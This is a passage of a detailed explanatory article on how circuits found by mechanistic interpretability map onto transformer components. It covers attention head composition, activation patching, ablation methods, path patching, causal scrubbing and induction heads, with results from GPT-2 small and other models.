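# How circuits found by mechanistic interpretability map onto transformer components

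## What are the parts of a transformer, and what is a circuit?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a neural network's outputs by working out the computations inside it. Researchers often compare it to reverse engineering a compiled program into readable source code. Most of the field's work on language models concerns the transformer, the architecture that nearly all of them use. A transformer is too large to explain at once, so researchers usually pick one narrow behaviour, such as supplying the right name at the end of a sentence, and look for the small part of the network that produces it, which they call a circuit.

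Published circuits are mostly sets of attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, together with the connections between them. Heads and MLP layers are the components into which the architecture divides a transformer. The designers chose that division before training, and the trained model's computation may not divide the same way.

The standard account of how the components fit together comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They rewrote the transformer's equations in an equivalent form that would be very slow to run but is easier to analyze. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, still explains the architecture in their terms.

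### One token's path through the model

Circuit researchers often study GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP. A common task in this research is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should complete a sentence such as "After Mary and John sat down for lunch, John passed the salt to" with "Mary".

The model first splits the text into tokens, which here are mostly whole words. For each token it looks up a vector of 768 numbers, the embedding, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting state of the residual stream, the vector at each position that every component reads from and adds its output to.

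The vector at the last token, "to", initially holds only that token's identity and position. In each layer, the 12 heads read the vectors at this position and all earlier ones, and add information from them to the vector at "to". The MLP layer then takes only the updated vector at "to" as input and adds its own output. After 12 layers, a final matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector into about 50,000 scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Since the MLP layers and the unembedding process each position separately, the name "Mary" can influence the prediction only if some attention head carries information about it to the last position.

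Inside an MLP layer, one matrix expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, a fixed nonlinear function acts on each number separately, and a second matrix reduces the result to 768. The 3,072 values after the nonlinearity are the layer's neurons. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the layer's output as a sum with one term per neuron. Each neuron has an input vector, which determines what pattern in the residual stream activates it, and an output vector, which the layer adds to the stream in proportion to the activation. MLP layers contain about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues made the least progress on these layers, and most of their analysis covers small models without them.

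Components only add to the residual stream. To remove something, a component has to add the negative of what is there, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this. The final vector at "to" is therefore a sum of 157 terms: the original embedding, the outputs of 144 heads and the outputs of 12 MLP layers. Because the unembedding is linear, it can act on each term separately, so the logit for "Mary" is the sum of 157 contributions (ignoring normalisation, discussed below).

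This lets researchers see which components raise or lower the answer's score, but it covers only direct effects. A head in layer 3 also changes what every later layer receives, and those layers respond nonlinearly. The head's own term in the sum may be tiny even when its influence through other components is large.

### Why heads can be studied one by one

An attention head has four weight matrices. In GPT-2 small, W_Q, W_K and W_V each turn a vector of 768 numbers into one of 64, and W_O turns 64 numbers back into 768. Let X be the residual stream written as a table, with one row per token position. The head then works in three steps:

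1. It multiplies each row of X by W_Q, W_K and W_V, which gives every position a query, a key and a value.
2. It takes the dot product of each position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, divides by the square root of 64, and applies softmax. Each position now has a set of weights that add up to one. Together they form the attention pattern, A_h.
3. It averages the values using those weights. The result is A_h X W_V, with 64 numbers per position.

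The usual program code then does something that seems to mix the heads together. It lays the 12 results side by side, so that each position has 12 × 64 = 768 numbers, and multiplies this long row by a single 768 × 768 output matrix. But a row of numbers times a matrix is just a weighted sum of the matrix's rows. Cut the output matrix into 12 blocks of 64 rows, and each block meets the result of exactly one head:

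[r_1, r_2, …, r_12] W_O = r_1 W_O1 + r_2 W_O2 + … + r_12 W_O12

The output of the whole attention layer is therefore a sum over its heads h, each with its own matrices:

attention output = Σ_h A_h X W_V W_O

The two versions are exactly equal. Programmers prefer the side-by-side version because one large multiplication runs faster than 12 small ones. The sum is useful for interpretability because a researcher can delete or replace one head's term without changing what the other heads in that layer compute.

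In this form the four matrices matter only in pairs. Elhage and colleagues call the product W_V W_O the OV circuit, for output and value. It determines what the head copies from a position and how it writes it to the destination. They call the product of W_Q and the transpose of W_K the QK circuit, for query and key. It determines how strongly each position attends to each other one. The QK and OV circuits are the two halves of a single head, whereas the circuit for a task usually spans many heads and layers. Both products are 768 × 768 matrices, but everything passes through 64 numbers, so a head can read and write only a small part of the residual stream.

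Where an attention head attends can be separated from what information it moves. If we record all of a model's attention patterns in one run and hold them fixed in a second, then in a model without MLP layers, and ignoring normalisation, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, because the only nonlinearity is in computing the attention patterns.

The separation between the QK and OV circuits can also cause errors. In a one-layer network, Elhage and colleagues found a head that had learned to complete "keep … in" with "mind" and "keep … at" with "bay". Its QK circuit compares the current token ("in" or "at") with the earlier token "keep". Its OV circuit uses "keep" to boost certain next tokens, without access to the current token. So a head that boosts both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must also boost "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues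 observed such errors frequently.

### How one head feeds another

Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so they cannot affect one another. Heads in earlier layers add their outputs to the residual stream, which heads in later layers then read. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways an earlier head can affect a later one, depending on which of the later head's inputs the earlier head's output enters.

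In Q-composition, the earlier head alters the later head's query, which changes which keys the current position matches. In K-composition, it alters the keys. For example, an early head may copy information about each token into the next position. In the text "Jane Smith", the vector at "Smith" then contains information about "Jane". When "Jane" appears again, a later head can match it against that information, attend to "Smith" and predict that "Smith" comes next. This later head is called an induction head, and it is the best-known example of K-composition.

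Unlike Q- and K-composition, V-composition doesn't change the later head's attention pattern. The later head passes on information that the earlier head has already moved, so the pair acts as a single "virtual" head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. For example, two heads that each attend one token back would together fetch information from two tokens back. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers that could form virtual heads, and longer chains are also possible. Elhage and colleagues found that virtual heads contributed little in the two-layer model they examined most closely, but suspected that such heads might contribute more in larger models.

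One can estimate composition from the weights alone, without running the model. Elhage and colleagues multiply the matrix the earlier head writes through by the matrix the later head reads through, then divide the size of the product by the size of each matrix. A high ratio means that the later head reads from the directions the earlier head writes to. Their first published diagram of these scores was wrong because of a software error. The corrected diagram still showed the main finding, K-composition between induction heads and a head that attends to the previous token. It also showed composition they had not reported, between two of the induction heads and a head that attends to the last several tokens.

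Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces*, compare the angles between the subspaces that two heads use. This newer measure seems to pick out the known interactions on the IOI task more clearly than the older score. But weights can show only that two heads can interact. Whether they do on a given prompt depends on what is in the residual stream and where the heads attend.

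### The model as a graph

Because the outputs of a transformer's components are added together, the model can naturally be drawn as a network. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) defines a computational graph whose nodes are the attention heads, the MLP layers, the input and the output. An edge runs from one node to another if the second receives the first one's output, and each node's input is the sum of what arrives along its edges. In the code, layer 12 receives a single vector from layer 11, but that vector is a sum that includes the output of every earlier component, so the graph has an edge from each of them.

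Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, which is the total number entering the attention heads, the MLP layers and the output. A head in layer 1 has one possible sender, the embedding. Each completed layer adds 13 more (12 heads and an MLP layer), so a head in layer 12 has 144. The sender counts for the 12 layers add up to 870. Each layer has 12 heads, and each head has separate query, key and value inputs, so the heads receive 870 × 36 = 31,320 edges. An MLP layer has the same senders as a head in its layer, plus the layer's 12 heads, so the MLP layers receive 870 + 144 = 1,014 edges. The output receives 157, one for each term in the sum described earlier.

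*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026), a study of post-training that concentrates a behaviour into fewer edges, counts only 2,041 edges in the same model. Each head is still a separate sender, but the count fits a graph where each layer has one shared attention input instead of 36. The same rule reproduces the study's figure of 43,993 edges for Qwen3-4B, a newer model with 36 layers of 32 heads.

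| Receiving end | Edges in Hanna and colleagues | Edges in Senthil Kumar |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 31,320 | 870 |
| MLP layers | 1,014 | 1,014 |
| Output | 157 | 157 |
| Total | 32,491 | 2,041 |

Both counts are correct, but they are not interchangeable. A circuit of 100 edges would be 0.3% of the larger graph and 4.9% of the smaller one. Cutting one edge from a head to a later attention layer in the smaller graph is equivalent to cutting 36 edges in the larger one, so we cannot tell from the experiment which of the 12 receiving heads depended on the information, or whether it entered through a query, a key or a value.

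The granularity of the graph is the size of the unit that a researcher chooses as a node. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat this choice as a standard step in any circuit study, which researchers make before the experiments begin and revisit if the explanation is unsatisfying. Nodes can be whole attention heads and MLP layers, separate queries, keys and values, or individual neurons, of which GPT-2 small has 36,864. Researchers can also give each component a separate node at every token position. The graph has to match the model's actual computation, but many different graphs meet this requirement.

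### Complications in real and newer models

Before a component reads the residual stream, the model normalises the vector, rescaling it to a standard size. GPT-2 uses layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector's 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Subtracting the mean and applying the learned constants are fixed operations, so they can be folded into the neighbouring weight matrices. Dividing by the standard deviation can't be folded in, because the standard deviation depends on everything in the stream. If a component adds a vector that doubles the standard deviation, every existing contribution is halved when the next component reads the stream.

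Researchers usually get around this by recording the scaling factor from an actual run and treating it as a constant, which makes the contributions add up again. Elhage and colleagues note that paths through different layers have different scaling factors, so their strengths are hard to compare. There is some evidence that the coupling can matter for the computation itself. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) describes a "circuit collapse", in which a head's attention jumps to a different token, and reports that this happens at a rate of 1% when vector sizes vary by around 10%.

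Gemma 3, a newer open model from Google, applies an extra normalisation to the attention output after summing the heads, so the heads' contributions to the residual stream are no longer fully independent. Senthil Kumar handles this by computing the scaling factor from the complete sum and applying it to each head's share. Across GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, the separate head terms then add up to the model's own attention output with an error of less than one part in a million, so the split into heads still holds, at least arithmetically.

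Many recent models also use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. Each head keeps its own W_Q and its own block of the output matrix, so the sum over heads still holds. But if four heads share a key, changing that key alters the attention of all four, so it no longer makes sense to draw four separate edges into it. Latent attention extends the sharing to all the heads in a layer, which compute their queries, keys and values from the same compressed vectors. *Output Latent Spaces in Multihead Attention* (McCormick, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 compress a vector of 7,168 numbers to 512 for keys and values, and to 1,536 for queries.

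### Circuits, polysemantic units and superposition

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea of a circuit for InceptionV1, an image classifier, and researchers later applied the idea to transformers. The paper defines a circuit as a subgraph whose nodes are features and whose edges are the weights between features in adjacent layers. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations that responds to something recognisable, and in InceptionV1 it was often a single neuron. For example, the incoming weights of one car-detecting neuron showed that it responded to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom.

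Researchers studying transformers kept the word "circuit" but changed what counts as a node. Hanna and colleagues define a task's circuit as the minimal subgraph whose behaviour on that task is faithful to that of the whole model. Their nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, which need not each represent a single concept. Because the definition concerns the subgraph's behaviour, a list of components can satisfy it before anyone understands what any of them computes.

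Olah and colleagues also found the main obstacle to identifying circuits from individual neurons. Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations. Such neurons can arise when a network spreads a feature over neurons that mainly detect something else. In the layer after the car detector, the network spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detected dogs, instead of giving it a dedicated neuron. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same image, later layers can still distinguish the two.

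Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents or computes more things than it has dimensions, neurons or heads, by letting them overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced it deliberately in very small networks. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was active only rarely, the network stored extra features along directions that were not quite at right angles. This caused some interference between features, which a nonlinear function at the output could mostly filter out. A purely linear network never stored extra features. They also built cases in which a network computed the absolute value of its inputs while the features were in superposition.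 They cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

Large transformers do face pressure in that direction. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to one, and all of them have to pass their outputs to later layers through the stream. Attention heads are also scarce. GPT-2 small has only 144 for everything it does with context. If heads also carry out several unrelated computations, a circuit made of whole heads will include computation unrelated to the task.

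## How do researchers test whether a part belongs to a circuit?

A claim such as "this head supplies the name Mary" means that the head writes something favouring "Mary" and that the model's answer depends on it. Researchers can often check the first part by looking at a single run of the model. To check the second, they have to change what the head writes and see whether the answer changes.

### Observing a head

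The simplest check is to look at a head's attention pattern. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found three heads in GPT-2 small that, on the IOI task, attend from the last token to the name the model should supply. On average, 0.59 of their attention goes to that name.

A second kind of observation is direct logit attribution, which measures what a head adds to the answer's score. Since the logits are sums over components, a researcher can take one head's output at the last position, o_h, and calculate how much it adds to Mary's lead over John:

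contribution of head h = o_h · (u_Mary − u_John) / s

Here u_Mary and u_John are the unembedding vectors for the two names, and s is the scaling factor of the final normalisation, recorded from the same run. A result of 1.5 means that the head raised Mary's logit by 1.5 relative to John's. Wang and colleagues left out the scaling factor and found that the more the three heads attended to a name, the more they raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

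Researchers can also project a vector onto the whole vocabulary and read off the highest-scoring tokens. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes how this is done with the residual stream between layers, where it is called the logit lens, and with the outputs of attention and MLP layers.

None of these observations establishes cause. An attention weight shows where a head reads from, but later components may not use what it copied. Direct logit attribution measures only a component's direct effect on the logits. For example, Wang and colleagues found four heads that matter because they change where the three name-copying heads attend. A head can do that without directly changing either name's logit.

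Direct logit attribution also can't predict the effect of removing a head. The three name-copying heads had the largest positive direct effects on the answer. But when Wang and colleagues disabled all three, the logit difference between the names fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

### Activation patching

Activation patching changes one activation and measures the effect on the output. It needs two prompts of the same length that differ in a single respect. For the IOI task, the clean prompt could be "After Mary and John sat down for lunch, John passed the salt to", where the answer is "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary passes the salt, so the answer is "John". The usual measure is the logit difference, which here is always the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The experiment has three runs:

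1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one head's output with the saved clean one. The later layers then compute their outputs from the altered residual stream.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express the result as the share of the logit difference that the patch recovers:

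share recovered = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is +4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one, and that patching one head raises the corrupted prompt's difference to 0. The head recovers (0 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 4/8, or half, of the gap between the two prompts. A head with no effect would leave the difference at −4 and score 0. A head that works against the right answer might lower it to −5 and score −0.125.

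Researchers repeat the third run for every head, which takes 144 runs per pair of prompts in GPT-2 small, and average the results over many pairs. Gradient-based estimates are much faster. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the technique for non-experts, describes sweeps over layers, token positions and prompt pairs as normal research practice.

A recovered share of one half can be misleading because it corresponds to a logit difference of 0, which means only that the two names are tied. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that a patch can produce a tie by damaging the model. On the corrupted prompt the model strongly favours "John", so almost any disruption will lower John's logit and shrink the gap. They recommend looking at the two logits separately. If Mary's logit rose, the head probably supplied useful information, but if only John's fell,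 the patch may just have damaged the model.

Both papers still prefer the logit difference to the alternatives. A head that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't change it, so researchers don't mistake that head for part of the IOI circuit. The logit difference is also roughly linear in the components' outputs, whereas probability is not. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. Accuracy is cruder still, since it changes only when a patch changes the model's answer.

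Measuring probability can also miss heads that make the right answer less likely. GPT-2 small has two such heads on the IOI task. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most. As a result, they detected only one of the two heads when they measured probability, but both when they measured the logit difference.

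### Choosing the corrupted prompt

Patching finds only the components that handle the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". If the other prompt is "The Louvre is in", patching finds the components that deal with the landmark. If the other prompt is the same sentence in Italian, patching finds the components that represent the language. Neither experiment would find a component that recognises statements about places, because it would do the same thing on all three prompts.

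Zhang and Nanda found that this choice greatly affects the results. They missed most of the three name-copying heads when they changed only the second mention of the repeated name, as in the salt example, but almost every version of the method found all three when they changed the first mention and the other name instead.

Some earlier work corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of important tokens. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used this approach to argue that GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, recalls facts in its early-to-middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment, first with noise and then by swapping in a similar landmark. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out with the swap.

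Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that didn't occur in training, and they found some evidence for this on the IOI task. The name-copying heads normally put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. With noise, they put 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the wrong one. Restoring the heads that steer this attention then recovered only 49% of the logit difference, whereas it recovered all of it when the prompt had been corrupted by swapping names.

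The peak also depended on patching several neighbouring layers at once, as Meng and colleagues had done. With noise, patching 3, 5 or 10 layers together gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. The layers may have a joint effect that none of them has alone, so the result applies to the group as a whole.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Researchers test whether a model needs a head by ablating it, which means replacing its output with something uninformative. Each of the three common replacements implies a different definition of switching a head off.

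| Ablation | Replacement for the head's output | Meaning of "switched off" |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | The head adds nothing |
| Mean | The head's average output over a set of prompts | The head adds the same thing on every prompt |
| Resample | The head's output on another prompt | The head adds something normal, but for the wrong prompt |

Zero ablation is the simplest kind of ablation, but later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant, so removing it can cause damage unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation and switched to mean ablation.

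Mean ablation keeps the constant part of a head's output, but the average may be a vector that the head never produces. For example, a head might write +1 in some direction when the subject is singular and −1 when it is plural. If both are equally common, the mean is 0, which the head never writes. Resampling always inserts an output the head produced on another input. However, if it puts the plural value into a singular sentence, it changes the head's contribution by 2, twice as much as mean ablation does, and gives later components false information.

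*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a proposal from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues for resampling. When researchers say that a head doesn't matter for a task, they usually mean that its output contains no information relevant to the task, and rarely that the model would work equally well without it. Resampling tests directly whether the output contains relevant information, because the output keeps its usual properties but loses its connection to the current prompt.

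The choice of prompts to average over or sample from also matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. This keeps the information that a name appears at a certain position but removes which name it is. If they had averaged over ordinary IOI sentences, the average would also have kept the information that one name is repeated, because every such sentence repeats a name.

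*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where two interventions produce different results for the same heads. Over many prompts like "The organization estimates that 50-", GPT-2 small continues with another number with probability 88.1%. For two heads, adding noise to the number they read lowered this probability to 82.5% and 83.9%. Replacing their outputs with those from a prompt containing a different number left it at about 88%. The heads may help the model detect that a number is present, whatever its value. If so, they belong to the circuit for continuing with a number but not to the circuit for choosing which number.

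### Why the two directions of patching can disagree

The worked example above used denoising, which copies clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising, a form of resample ablation, copies corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the activation is necessary for the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two methods are not symmetric.

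Suppose that heads A and B both feed a later component that produces the answer. In the OR case, correct information from either head is enough. In the AND case, the component needs correct information from both. Patching only one of the two heads gives these results:

| | Clean output into corrupted run | Corrupted output into clean run |
|---|---|---|
| OR | Behaviour returns | No change |
| AND | No change | Behaviour breaks |

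In the OR case, corrupting A alone has no effect because B still works. In the AND case, restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted. A researcher who patched one head at a time, in only one direction, would miss both heads in one of the two cases.

This also means that recovered shares are not fractions of a whole, because they add up to 1 only if the heads contribute independently. Denoising gives A and B a share of 1 each in the OR case, for a total of 2, and 0 each in the AND case, for a total of 0. Both heads in the AND case are counterexamples to the claim in *PatchLens* that an unchanged output means the relevant information was encoded elsewhere.

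Both cases occur in real models. The heads that take over when the name-copying heads are disabled behave roughly like an OR, though they compensate only partly. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backups made up about 70% of the lost effect, so an ablation would show only the remaining 30%. An AND can arise when a later head depends on an earlier one.

Heimersheim and Nanda use an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" to illustrate a further difficulty. A head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". Noising finds the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, but denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean activation already reflects the earlier steps. Restoring that activation restores the behaviour without revealing the rest of the circuit.

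Researchers patch components one at a time, but to confirm a proposed circuit they also corrupt everything outside it at once and check that the model still shows the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow differences between prompts when searching for components, and a wide range of prompts for this final check.

### Path patching

Patching a head changes the input of every later component, so it can't show which of them used the information. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, tests a single connection. It has a sender, which is a head, and a receiver, which can be the query, key or value input of a later head or the final residual stream. The procedure is as follows:

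1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an altered one, and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again, giving the sender its output from the altered prompt and holding every other head at its original output. Record the input that the receiver would now get.
3. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded value. Everything after the receiver responds normally.

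The change in the logit difference measures the effect of that connection. Wang and colleagues used this measurement to work backward from the output. They first looked for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect the queries of those heads, and so on.

In the second run they let the MLP layers respond to the change, so their "direct" connections include routes through MLP layers. In a graph where each MLP layer is a separate node, such as the one Hanna and colleagues use, one of these connections could correspond to several edges.

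Path patching can also distinguish circuits that look the same under ordinary patching. For example, component A might influence the output only through component B, or it might influence the output directly while B strengthens or weakens the signal. Ordinary patching shows that both components matter in either case, but path patching can test whether A has a direct path to the output.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, f_0 and f_1, each of which adds its result to the stream:

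output = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path through the network. To test the hypothesis that f_1 makes no use of f_0's output, we replace x with another input, x′, on that path only:

f_1(f_0(x′) + x) + f_0(x) + x

If the hypothesis is right, swapping the supposedly unimportant paths doesn't change the output. In practice the output nearly always changes somewhat, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report the proportion explained. This is 100% if the swap has no effect, and 0% if it has as much effect as swapping all the paths under study.

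They used this measure to test the standard account of induction heads, in which the heads work through K-composition with a head that attends to the previous token, in a small two-layer model without MLP layers. The simplest version explained only 28.2%. Adding more paths, including ones that let the heads compare several recent tokens, raised this to 73.5%. They also found that one of the induction heads raised the predicted probability of any token that had already appeared.

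An incomplete set of paths can still score high. If several identical heads determine the output by majority vote, a set containing a bare majority of them already fully explains the output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore describe the score as a measure of sufficiency.

### Causal scrubbing

The methods described so far test where a computation happens, while causal scrubbing also tests claims about what each part represents. The researcher states a hypothesis as a small graph of understandable steps, each matched to a part of the model. An algorithm then swaps activations between inputs in every way that should make no difference if the hypothesis is true.

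Suppose a model receives three numbers and should report whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results, and part C is irrelevant. When the input is (5, 6, 7), the algorithm may replace A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. It may take C's activation from any input. The second and third numbers shouldn't affect A, so the algorithm may replace them before they reach A. It works back from the output to the inputs and makes all these swaps together. If the model performs much worse afterwards, something in the hypothesis is wrong or missing.

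Redwood Research used this method on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. The model kept 88% of its performance under one pair of claims about its heads, 84% under another pair, and 72% under all three claims together. For induction heads, on text where induction was likely to help, the simple account preserved 35% of performance and a refined account preserved 86%.

A false hypothesis can still pass causal scrubbing. If two features always occur together in the data, the test can't show which of them a part detects. The post *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* describes tests on artificial graphs whose workings were known. In one, causal scrubbing gave a perfect score to the hypothesis "x_0 > x_1" for a graph that actually compared 1/x_0 with 1/x_1, since both comparisons give the same answers for positive numbers. A worse failure occurs when the swaps improve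 the output on some inputs and harm it on others, because the average can stay the same even though the hypothesis predicts different outputs from the model's.

Few researchers adopted the full method. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the proposal, suggested in a later comment on it that the method is tedious to implement and makes explanations look bad because, in Shlegeris's view, they are bad. Another commenter replied that it had worked fairly well on toy models, including one that does modular arithmetic. The ideas have also lasted in a more theoretical form in Geiger (2025), which describes activation patching, path patching and causal scrubbing in a common mathematical language called causal abstraction.

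### Current practice

Circuit studies in 2026 still use pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a system to find circuits in GPT-2 small by removing edges. To test a circuit, Khadka runs the model on the clean prompt, overwrites every edge outside the circuit with its value from the corrupted run, and compares the output with the full model's using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. KL divergence counts any departure from the full model as an error, whereas with the logit difference, a circuit that omits the heads that make the right answer less likely can seem to perform better than the full model.

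Researchers now often also add a random control, because removing many components will harm a model even if they have nothing to do with the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares the damage from ablating a circuit with the damage from ablating a random set with the same number of heads and MLP layers. Khadka checks that an equally large random set of edges can't reproduce the behaviour.

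Noise corruption had become uncommon by 2024, according to Heimersheim and Nanda. Researchers still use zero ablation despite the arguments against it. Li and Subramani used it for their main experiments and reached the same conclusions when they repeated the experiments with mean ablation.

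## Which jobs have attention heads and MLP layers been found to do?

A common rule of thumb is that attention heads move information and MLP layers transform it. Part of this follows from the architecture, since only heads can move information between positions. But a head can also transform what it moves, because its OV circuit can turn one vector into a very different one. Experiments have found that whether heads do this depends on the task. Researchers have studied four tasks in particular detail: repeating a sequence, choosing a name, comparing years and recalling a fact.

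### Induction heads

An induction head completes a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, using K-composition with a head that attends to the previous token. Suppose a passage contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again. In the two-layer model without MLP layers that Elhage and colleagues studied, a first-layer head adds information about "Harry" to the vector at "Potter". The induction head, in the second layer, matches its query at the second "Harry" against this information and attends to "Potter". Its OV circuit then copies that token, which raises the logit for "Potter".

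One head can't do this alone. Its attention score depends only on the vectors at the two positions it compares, and in the first layer the vector at "Potter" contains nothing about the token before it. After the first head has acted, the score from position i to an earlier position j includes the term

x_i W x_(j−1)

Here x_i is the embedding of the current token, x_(j−1) is the embedding of the token just before position j, and W combines weights from both heads. If W gives a large value whenever the two tokens are the same, the head attends to the token after the earlier copy of the current token. If there is no earlier copy, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and has almost no effect.

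Elhage and colleagues tested this account on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still found the right positions, even though knowing which words usually follow one another doesn't help on such text. They also checked the weights for signs of copying and matching. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. For a matrix that turns attended tokens into logits, a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination, which is roughly copying. A random matrix would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive. In the induction heads, the eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive for both the copying matrix and the matching matrix W.

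Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for induction heads in 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They couldn't read the mechanism from the weights of models with MLP layers, so they defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. To count as one, a head has to attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token and raise that token's logit.

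Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, meaning models' ability to predict tokens better later in a text than near its start. They measured this as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, where loss is a penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability. The difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss) during a short period early in training, when induction heads also appeared. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, never showed this increase. When they changed the architecture so that each key was a mixture of the current token's key and the previous one's, a single head could do induction, and in-context learning then developed in one-layer models too.

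The most direct evidence comes from ablation. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning disappeared. They considered the ablations only suggestive for small models with MLP layers. For larger models, they had no ablations and relied mainly on induction heads and in-context learning appearing together, but they pointed out that these models might develop other useful combinations of heads at the same time.

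*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes ablations in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, which had to learn the structure of synthetic token sequences from context. With all induction heads set to zero, the two smaller models predicted at chance level, and the largest did much worse but still better than chance. Removing an equal number of other heads had little effect. This supports a causal role for induction heads in larger models, but because the task was artificial, we can't infer how much in-context learning on ordinary text depends on them.

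Some induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model also did something more abstract than copying. When the model read a text in one language and then in another, a head in layer 7 attended to the earlier word whose translation should come next. This head scored 0.20 on a measure of literal copying, compared with 0.89 for a head that repeated text. Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers process its output further. Another head matched patterns in lines that each followed one of several templates. At "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish", which also combines a month with an animal, and not to "grey bird". About 65% of its attention went to the correct earlier lines.

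Induction heads may also work in more than one way. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a mechanism based on positions. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and records its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position. This mechanism uses Q-composition instead of K-composition.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how induction heads form during training. For a simplified transformer trained on a minimal task, they showed that the training time needed for an induction head to form grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context would roughly quadruple that time.

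### Indirect object identification

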